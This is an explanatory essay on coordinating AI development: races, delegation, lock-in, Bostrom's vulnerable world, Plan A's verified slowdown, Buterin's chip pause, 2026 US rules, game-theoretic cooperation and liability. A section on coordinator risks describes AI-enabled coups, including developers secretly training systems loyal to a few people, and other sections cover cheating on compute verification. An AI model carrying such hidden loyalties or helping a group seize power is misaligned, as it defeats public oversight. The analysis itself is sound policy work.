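Rivals in a race need a common limit on their speed or on how much safety they give up. In the first example from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cut its safety because the follower could otherwise have overtaken it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. A rule that kept every team above 0.8 would remove that option. The leader could then choose total safety and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to zero. The leader would gain from such a rule, but only if the rule bound every team close enough to compete.

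Limiting gradual delegation requires keeping some decisions with people, and a few rules already aim to do this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In California, an insurer can't refuse to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary unless a doctor, not just an algorithm, has made that judgment. Such rules achieve little if people approve whatever the AI recommends, as the tax authority's auditors nearly always did. A useful rule would therefore also make people decide some cases without the AI's help.

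To avoid lock-in, which leaves far fewer long-run outcomes possible, people need arrangements they can revise. Constitutions can allow amendments, treaties can expire, and countries can let their citizens leave. But a coordinating actor could itself become permanent.

After a serious accident, everyone who uses the same kind of system may have to stop at once. Aviation regulators have managed this without a world authority. In March 2019, a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed within five months of the first. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States did so two days after that, when most other countries had already acted. Airlines had other planes to fly. Hospitals and banks with only one AI system could not stop so easily, and a company that was the only one to withdraw its model would lose customers to rivals whose models might have the same flaw.

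### From standards bodies to a singleton

The table ranks possible coordinating actors by what they can do to a party that refuses to cooperate.

| Actor | Power over a party that refuses | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Withholds its approval | Common tests and incident reports |
| National regulator | Fines it or bans its products in one country | Decisions reserved for people, and a national stop |
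| Treaty organization | Inspects it and reports it to member states | A common pace and a joint stop across borders |
| One decisive actor who acts once | Forces it to accept a limit, then steps back | A sudden halt, or an agreement imposed on rivals |
| Singleton | Overrules it at any time | Every task except keeping its own power open to revision |

"Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system.

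The actor must be stronger when the parties gain more by ignoring it. Manufacturers follow a standard for electrical plugs because a plug that fits no socket is worthless. But the freight companies each gained $7 million a year by dropping their human reviewers, and few would give that up for a certificate. A regulator that inspected one company in five each year would need a fine of more than $35 million to make cheating unprofitable.

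An actor that is supposed to act once and then give up its power may be little safer than a singleton, because one act probably would not be enough. If it destroyed every advanced chip abroad, other countries could build new factories within years. It would have to keep watch and be ready to act again, which would make it close to a singleton. Buterin, in *d/acc*, discusses a related proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

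### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for strong coordinating actors in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments might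 have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Even so, some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

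- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

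Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few people who want destruction |
| 2a | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives | Powerful actors with a strong incentive |
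| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Very many people, each doing slight damage |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Ordinarily careful people who are unlucky |

Bostrom then considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals extremely well, or govern the world effectively. He expects little from the first two. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, although governments could slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing motives is hard because even a small temptation can lead enough people to do harm. In his example, an act saves each person a certain share of their income, but civilization collapses if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many. If people became so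 much more altruistic that it took 2 percent, the change would help only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

Extremely good policing could deal with many type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Defensive hardening protects against many of the same threats without surveillance. If filtered air and quick vaccines can stop any engineered virus, the police have less reason to monitor biology students at home. Hardening therefore weakens the case for watching everyone, which is one of the best arguments for it.

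Neither policing nor hardening removes the incentives behind types 2a and 2b. A state that can control everything its citizens do may still start an arms race or refuse to cut its emissions. Strong defenses would prevent the nuclear first strike in Bostrom's example, but he also mentions a race to build superintelligent AI, a type 2a case in which nobody attacks. He cites the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which he co-authored. Gradual delegation looks more like type 2b, since each company or ministry gives up a little human control for a modest saving.

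Type 0 is an accident in the strict sense, because the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A world government with the same scientists would have made the same mistake. If anyone survives such an accident, coordination can stop others from repeating it. Many accidents caused by trusted systems are also partly type 2a, for example when a company releases an update without testing it because a rival is ahead.

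Lock-in fits the scheme less well. A stable tyranny might kill few people and keep the economy growing, so it would not count as devastation under Bostrom's main definition, but he mentions a version of the hypothesis that covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

### Whether global governance follows

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive types 2a and 2b requires global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons to refuse. With effective governance, he writes, a problem like the first strike is trivial to solve, because the governing body forbids it. This is nearly true by definition, since by effective governance he means the ability to solve such problems reliably. It is less clear that people could build an institution with that ability.

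Bostrom's main evidence that looser cooperation fails is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and eliminating most of their weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet after decades of effort they had only partly disarmed. But looser cooperation has also had some successes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a type 2b problem, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government.

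Companies found affordable substitutes for those gases, but a country that gave up nuclear weapons would lose something it considered vital. Ordinary treaties therefore seem to work when cooperating means giving up little, and to work poorly when it means giving up a lot. A treaty might be enough to protect human decisions if Christiano is right that keeping people in charge of AI requires very little sacrifice, but it might not be if Critch is right that small advantages go to whoever cares least about human control.

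Bostrom's conclusion follows if the aim is a guarantee against any black ball, but not if the four risks are taken one at a time. Few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, so an agreement on the pace of development needs far fewer members than an agreement on carbon dioxide. The governing body Bostrom asks for would have to prevent the worst disasters, but not make states cooperate on trade or taxes.

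His point about timing is harder to answer. Governments can take decades to negotiate an agreement, and one country may change its mind just as another is persuaded. Yet the danger might become obvious only shortly before protection has to be in place, or even afterward. This is a good reason to prepare inspections and common tests early, even for people who hope nobody will need them.

### Plan A

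The most detailed recent plan for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, released in July 2026. It is a story about the years to 2040, with supplements on how each part would work. The group called it a recommendation, not a prediction (*AI 2040*, 2026). In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026).

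Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of the two.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centers use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
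3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
4. They set a common ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek go on training models below the ceiling.

In the mid-2030s, the governments keep AI capabilities capped at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centers and use them to research how to align smarter AI.

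The plan assumes that both sides will cheat as much as they can. If China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, and progress depended only on computing power, the hidden chips would take about eleven years to do what all its chips could do in two months. The AI Futures Project's own, more careful estimate is also somewhat over a decade. After that the agreement becomes less safe, and it might not last that long. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted decades but broke down over Ukraine, and the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years. He therefore thinks the countries should go as fast as safety allows.

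This is close to what the first task requires for the race. *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It proposes a coalition, also led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances altogether and restrict some research as well as large training runs. People could keep using today's safe applications. A halt leaves less to negotiate each year than a rising ceiling, but it would have to last longer.

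*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the governments would watch each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban. The critique asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In reply, the plan's side concedes that the arrangement has little structure, but maintains that muddling through with good information would still be better than the present race. That seems right as a comparison with today, but it will not reassure a government that has to decide whether to put much of its economy within a rival's reach.

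Another objection in the critique is that China might not want the deal. By its estimate, the United States leads in AI models by about eight months, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. The reply is that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to sign. If so, the best time for an agreement is when each side thinks it might lose, which is also when the race is closest and most dangerous.

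To enforce the deal, each country would be able to destroy the other's AI chips, but doing so would mean losing its own. According to the critique, radar can show a missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Also, if defenses stopped nearly every attack, neither country could carry out the threat unless both had deliberately left their data centers vulnerable. Inspections, too, would work only if the owner let the inspectors in. Governments would therefore have to agree on enforcement and build it into the machines before their defenses became too strong.

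Plan A does less for the other tasks. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that their AI is aligned, the governments in the story give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. The purpose is to prevent a coup or a war. But if the researchers were wrong, nobody could reverse the decision. The AI Futures Project, in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

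Some preparation does not need a treaty. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the United States should first regulate at home and then invite China to match it. IFP, a research organization, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft common guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance.

### Buterin's hardware pause

Buterin's proposal is much simpler. Large AI chips for industrial use would contain a trusted component that lets them run only if they receive a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. He wants it to be possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, and thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

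The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one company or army running while they shut down the rest. Buterin thinks this would make it harder for governments to exempt their militaries. Consumer laptops would be outside the scheme. The scheme would also work better in a well-defended world than a threat to destroy data centers, because the chips stop by default and nobody has to break in. Strong cyber defenses would help by making the signatures harder to forge.

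Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop the chips and hard to keep them running. Suppose each body has a 1 in 1,000 chance per week of failing to sign by mistake, perhaps because of a strike or a computer failure. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is then

1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percent. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would be only about 1 in 6,400, but then a body that saw a danger could not stop the chips by itself. A week's grace period would prevent many mistaken shutdowns, at the cost of a slower response in an emergency. A group that wanted the chips to keep running in spite of a danger would have to control all three bodies, whereas a group that wanted to hold the world to ransom would need only one.

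Buterin says he would support this only if he were convinced that liability rules were not strong enough. Even so, the proposal is a notable concession from the best-known advocate of decentralized defense, because he accepts that defenses may not be ready in time and that only a body with power over everyone can gain the time to finish them. He concedes much less than Bostrom argues for, since the three bodies could stop the chips but not choose who uses them or what for. He calls the scheme a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

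The pause would be most useful as a joint stop after a serious failure. It is a crude way to control a race, and it would not help keep decisions with people. If people had already delegated enough decisions, the three bodies might not dare to use the pause.

### What exists in December 2026

Most binding rules in the United States are state transparency laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. An Illinois law that also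 takes effect in 2027 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government has more influence over AI than its laws suggest, and it can already stop a model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But in November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not explain how the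 framework works.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

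| Measure | Races | Gradual delegation | Lock-in | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Published safety plans, but no speed limit | Little | Legislators can amend them | Incident reports, and audits in Illinois |
| Access before release | A wait of up to 30 days | Little | The president can change it alone | Tests, and at least one forced withdrawal |
| Proposals in Congress | Approval before release, or a limit on the growth of capabilities | Little | Congress could amend them | Power to block dangerous models |

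Most of these measures cover releasing a model or reporting an incident. A company could follow them all and still use an unreleased system for its own research, although the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act might notice. The column for gradual delegation is nearly empty because these measures regulate the companies that build AI, while tax authorities, hospitals and freight companies decide whether to hand over work to it. Rules for particular professions, like California's rule for insurers, probably affect those decisions more.

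None of the measures binds a developer in China that does not do business in the United States. If Congress limited how fast American companies could improve their models, the leader's advantage would shrink, which in the race model reduces safety. This is a reason to seek a matching limit abroad, as Kokotajlo suggests, but it doesn't justify having no rules at home, because requiring every American company to test its models would still remove one motive for cutting corners.

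### When the coordinator is the danger

Any institution strong enough to enforce a limit on everyone is also strong enough to do great harm. Buterin writes that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He says, for example, that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

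A central regulator's mistake affects every country, but so do some mistakes by national regulators. Suppose ten countries each have a regulator with a 10 percent chance of approving a disastrous AI system, and the harm stays within the country. On average one country suffers, and there is almost no chance that all ten do. If a single world regulator with the same error rate replaced them, the average would still be one, but there would be a 10 percent chance that all ten suffered. Separate regulators are therefore safer for this kind of harm.

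The answer changes if one country's mistake harms the whole world. With ten regulators, the chance that at least one of them approves the disastrous system is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single regulator. Bostrom describes a similar effect, the unilateralist's curse: if many people can each take an unwise step alone, somebody probably will. The example assumes that the regulators make independent mistakes and that the world regulator is no more careless than the national ones. It suggests that a common authority should handle the few dangers that cross every border, such as the pace of the most advanced AI, and leave countries to decide for themselves which judges and doctors to keep.

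Other people could also take over a coordinating body that its founders designed well. Bostrom, who argues for global governance, concedes that if a harmful ideology or interest group took over a world government, political progress could end, because that government might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could secretly train a system to serve particular people, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

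Armed coups nearly always fail in a defended world, but insiders could seize power mainly by using access they already have. The director of an international AI agency, for example, would not need to break into its computers. Once the director took control, the agency's defenses would also protect him.

Surveillance could make this worse. In Plan A, inspectors could read most of what passes through the world's AI systems. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan reserves up to 100 billion chips' worth of computing power for services that don't promise to delete users' data, and up to 100,000 chips' worth, a millionth as much, for services that are guaranteed not to keep it. According to the reply, the plan could work with much more private computing. But as one commenter on the critique observed, every plan that spreads power has a very similar version that doesn't, and the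 governments carrying out the plan might prefer that version.

### Safeguards

Several of the proposed safeguards divide the power to act. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only when several independent parties give permission, and that reveal only the information a decision requires. Buterin's three signatures follow the same principle. Dividing power protects people as long as the parties stay independent, but their independence is doubtful if they all take advice from the same AI.

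The people inside the institution also need oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the team measuring the risk of catastrophe be separate from the teams managing it, and that the project prepare for an internal power grab. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties, and give access to powerful AI to several parts of government instead of only one. Shared access matters because a parliament or court with much weaker AI than the agency it supervises may not be able to tell when the agency is misleading it.

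A narrow mandate limits what a captured institution can do. Buterin's three bodies could cause enormous damage by stopping the chips, but they could not use the chips to spy on anyone. Plan A's inspectors would have far more information to abuse. But a narrow mandate may not cover the next danger, which is why Bostrom wants a general capacity. He argues that building a careful system in a calm period might keep frightened governments from building a much harsher one after a disaster. He also quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system would be difficult to dismantle and could fall into the wrong hands.

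Expiry dates are the most direct protection against entrenchment, but they work only if governments let the powers lapse. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date built into hardware would be harder to extend. Under Buterin's scheme as it stands, the three bodies could never dissolve without shutting down every chip that depends on them, which makes them permanent whether or not anyone still wants them. Manufacturers could instead build the chips to run without signatures after ten years, so governments that wanted to keep the scheme would have to agree to it again for each new generation of chips.

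## Coordination without a central authority

Governments would renew such an agreement only if each still expected to do better by keeping it than by leaving. Most cooperation between great powers works this way, since no court or police force can make them keep their promises. Rivals can sometimes hold one another to a common limit because each knows the others will retaliate if it cheats.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

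Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have agreed to develop AI at the same pace. Every year, each decides whether to keep to that pace or secretly go faster. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps the pace | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they played only once, both would cheat, and each would get 1 instead of 3. If they play every year, each can keep to the pace until it catches the other cheating, and then race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

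Whether the threat works depends on how much the developers care about the future. Their discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff this year. A developer that cooperates gets 3 every year. One that cheats gets 5 a year for the *T* years before its rival finds out, and 1 a year after that. The first *T* years make up a share 1 − δᵀ of the total value of the future, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

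3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵀ) + δᵀ, which is the same as δᵀ ≥ 0.5.

If detection takes one year, δ must be at least 0.5, so even a rather impatient developer will cooperate. If it takes four years, δ must be at least 0.84.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derived the same thresholds in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* for two companies that keep their prices high without discussing it. They were writing for the European Commission, which tries to stop such collusion, so the factors they expect to break up a cartel could also break up an agreement to slow down. One factor is the number of competitors. In their example, δ must be at least 0.5 with two companies, 0.67 with three and 0.9 with ten. Another is the law, since competition authorities usually ban explicit agreements between rivals, and AI companies might need permission to agree on a pace.

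### Catching cheaters in time

Verification is very important when there is no central authority. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a country may refuse to limit its own AI if it can't trust others to do the same. It describes six layers of checks, including security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure within a year is 99 percent for a project with 500 staff and 18 percent for one with 20. A developer that automates most of its research could therefore cheat with much less risk of exposure, and inspectors would have to rely more on monitoring the chips.

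Such equipment is not ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testing and installing it will take substantial time and recommends starting early. It adds that good verification could help bring about an agreement, so governments need not wait for a treaty before funding the research.

Checks can also raise false alarms. If A's model suddenly improves, B may not know whether A has hidden some chips or had a good idea. Under a grim trigger, one mistake would end cooperation forever. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a gentler strategy for companies that can't see one another's prices. After a suspicious drop in sales, they fight a price war just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, then go back to cooperating. AI developers could suspend an agreement in the same way, but they could not easily undo whatever they built during the suspension.

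### Keeping the game going

Threats of future retaliation work only if the players expect the game to continue. Suppose both developers have a discount factor of 0.95, but every year there is a 20 percent chance that a war ends the game and leaves them with nothing. Each then values next year only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 as much as this one, and cooperation fails if defection takes more than two years to detect. If strong defenses rule out the war, cooperation can survive a detection delay of up to 13 years.

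This is a large benefit of a defense-dominant world, where nobody can eliminate a rival to escape retaliation. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) gives a related reason for optimism. A state that fears attack may reject a deal that makes it richer if its rival would gain more, because the rival could spend the difference on weapons. When fighting is too expensive to be attractive, the state can accept the deal.

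However, a long future can also make it harder to reach an agreement. James Fearon argues in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that states have to bargain over the terms of a deal before they can enforce it. If a deal is worth $100 billion a year to a country and will last five years, holding out for a year to get 5 percent better terms costs $100 billion and gains only $20 billion. If the deal will last fifty years, the same delay gains $245 billion for the same cost. Countries that feel safe behind their defenses might therefore keep an agreement reliably once they had one, but spend years arguing over its terms while their companies raced.

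### A prize for finishing first

A permanent prize for the winner can undo all this. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a cheating developer gets so far ahead before its rival finds out that nobody can ever punish it, and it goes on collecting 5 a year. Cooperation then requires

(1 − *p*)δᵀ ≥ 0.5.

If *p* is 0.3, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when detection takes one year, and from 0.84 to 0.92 when it takes four years. If *p* is more than 0.5, no amount of patience is enough.

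Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about innovative industries, where a drastic invention reduces both the value of future cooperation and the harm rivals can do in retaliation. Even if defenses stopped the winner from conquering anyone, it could still take all the customers. Much therefore depends on whether a lead in AI lasts. If rivals usually catch up within months, *p* is small. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a short period of cheating might be enough to win permanently.

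### A disaster that would hurt both

Rivals may also hold back because they fear the same accident. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and assumes that once either gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, and threaten to race if either breaks away.

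Whether this works depends on the size of the danger and the delay in detection. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as capabilities could. Each year's worth of full-speed progress by a firm raises its profits at a rate of 20 percent, while each year's worth by its rival lowers them at a rate of 10 percent. The firm discounts the future at 30 percent a year. If the danger is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety research, the formulas give the following results.

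| Annual rate of disaster while capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest delay in detection at which the firms can cooperate |
|---|---|
| 4% | Cooperation always fails |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

If better defenses cut the rate from 8 to 6 percent, inspectors have to catch cheaters within 11 months instead of three and a half years. At 4 percent, even perfect inspectors can't prevent a race. Developers may care about harm to other people as well as to their own profits, which Fudenberg and Koh note would make restraint easier.

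*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always careless can expect 68 each if they avoid disaster. If the chance of disaster is 13 percent or lower, both players prefer to be careless, so they have no reason to cooperate.

Firms may race even where cooperation is possible. In the model with delayed detection, racing is always an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race. Public statements, such as the biggest developers' endorsement of a slower pace in September, may help by changing what each firm expects its rivals to do. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have also asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for a slower pace.

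*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives the conditions under which countries might keep to a moratorium even without any threat of retaliation. Suppose a country values victory at 1 and defeat at 0. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning if both countries observe the moratorium. Breaking it alone would raise this to 75 percent, but its AI would then have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. The leader will keep to the moratorium if it values a catastrophe at −1 or worse, and the laggard if it values one at −2 or worse. If strong defenses raise the value of defeat to 0.5, these thresholds rise to 0 and −0.5, so both countries have good reason to wait even if they consider a catastrophe less bad.

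### Elinor Ostrom's conditions

Fishers and farmers have often solved coordination problems by themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, who used to fight over the best fishing spots. They listed the spots, drew lots every September, and moved one spot along each day so that everybody had a turn at the good ones. A fisher who found someone else in his spot knew immediately who was cheating, and the others helped him because they expected their own turns at the good spots.

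Ostrom compared many such arrangements, including Swiss pastures and Spanish irrigation canals that people had shared for centuries. She found that the ones that lasted tended to meet eight conditions:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
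- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious violations.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups work within larger ones.

Leading AI developers meet some of these conditions. There are only a few of them, they understand the technology, and their engineers could design workable rules where outsiders would make mistakes. Small penalties would also suit them better than a grim trigger. For example, a company that reported a training run late could lose access to shared safety research for a month.

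But a boat is much easier to see than a secret training run. Ostrom's communities also had generations to improve their rules, while AI can change a great deal in a year. And fishers who cheated mostly harmed other fishers, so an agreement that suited the fishers was also fairly good for everyone affected. An agreement that suited five AI companies might leave the public with most of the danger.

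### Liability

One way to make companies take harm to the public into account is to let victims sue. Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that markets are good at improving safety when customers suffer immediate, obvious harm. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on someone else. Liability can help with harm to others by making the company pay for it.

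In *d/acc*, Buterin would rather put liability on the people who use AI than on the companies that build it, because users decide what it does. He expects liable users to demand systems that respond to their instructions and don't act on their own. Since many users could not pay for the damage from a disaster, he would also hold developers and companies that offer AI services responsible. He further proposes making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

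Liability could work well for the freight companies whose errors mostly harmed the public. Each saved $10 million a year by dropping its human reviewers, bore $0.5 million of the damage to the industry, and caused $25 million of harm to the public. If victims could recover all of that $25 million, no company would drop its reviewers. But if they could prove only a third of it, a company would pay them $8.3 million and still come out ahead. Victims would have to recover at least 38 percent of the harm to remove the company's gain.

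Some of the worst harms would never reach a court. Buterin admits that liability does not restrain militaries, which he considers the actors most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. His liability proposal also covers only damage that people can sue over. A taxpayer who gets a refund in minutes has no complaint against the tax authority's AI, even if the same system gradually leaves parliament unable to check how the authority applies the law. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one.

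### The Montreal Protocol

Countries can penalize one another for causing harm, without a common court, by refusing to trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-destroying gases is the best example. Nielsen points out that these gases had originally made refrigerators safer by replacing ammonia, which is poisonous. The market had led manufacturers to remove the danger to their customers but gave them no reason to remove the new danger to everyone else.

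The treaty banned its members from trading the gases with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and more of them as membership grew. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes, and eventually every country joined the treaty.

In the repeated game, a trade penalty of more than 2 points a year makes cheating unprofitable even in a single round, because the 5 points from cheating, minus the penalty, are then less than the 3 points from cooperating. The players no longer need to be patient, but they do need to detect cheating and be willing to impose the penalty, which also reduces their own trade.

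Emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, began rising again after 2012, but scientists did not report the increase until 2018. The following year they traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. The treaty survived this delay of about five years, probably because substitutes were affordable and few other countries wanted to cheat. An AI agreement might not survive such a delay if cheating could bring a permanent lead.

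Trade penalties could still have some force, because AI depends on equipment that few companies can make. Nielsen describes how ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, which several people in the industry think would be surprisingly hard to copy. If ASML sold only to members of an agreement, others would have a good reason to join. Strong defenses would not weaken this penalty, because withholding sales does not require an attack. But the United States has been pressing ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China, so the penalty would give China less reason to join unless joining lifted the existing restrictions.

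Trade rules are a poor way to protect human decisions. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting gases but not containing them. They dropped the idea as impractical because customs officers can't easily tell from a finished circuit board which gas the factory used to clean it. It would be just as hard to tell from an insurance policy whether a person or an AI had approved it.

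### Bargaining by AI

AI could make private agreements much cheaper to reach. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts themselves if bargaining cost nothing. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* imagines that everyone has an AI agent to bargain for them. In his example, a delivery truck's operator wants to use a street where a child has asthma. Suppose the families on the street would accept $6 to put up with the fumes. If a detour costs $4, the truck takes the detour. If it costs $10, the operator pays the families and the truck drives through. The agents settle this in a moment, without a city council having to ban trucks.

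The hospitals that all wanted the best medical model could use the same method. Their agents could work out which hospitals would lose least from choosing the second-best model, and the others could pay those hospitals to choose it. The region would then have a backup without any health authority ordering it.

Agents might also help rivals trust each other. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Critch and colleagues on programs that can read one another's code. If each side's program can verify that the other cooperates only with programs that cooperate, neither side can gain by cheating. Detection in effect takes no time, so the penalty for cheating isn't discounted (δ⁰ = 1) and the players don't need to be patient. However, governments would still have to inspect the computers to confirm that each side is running the code it showed the other and has no second program hidden elsewhere.

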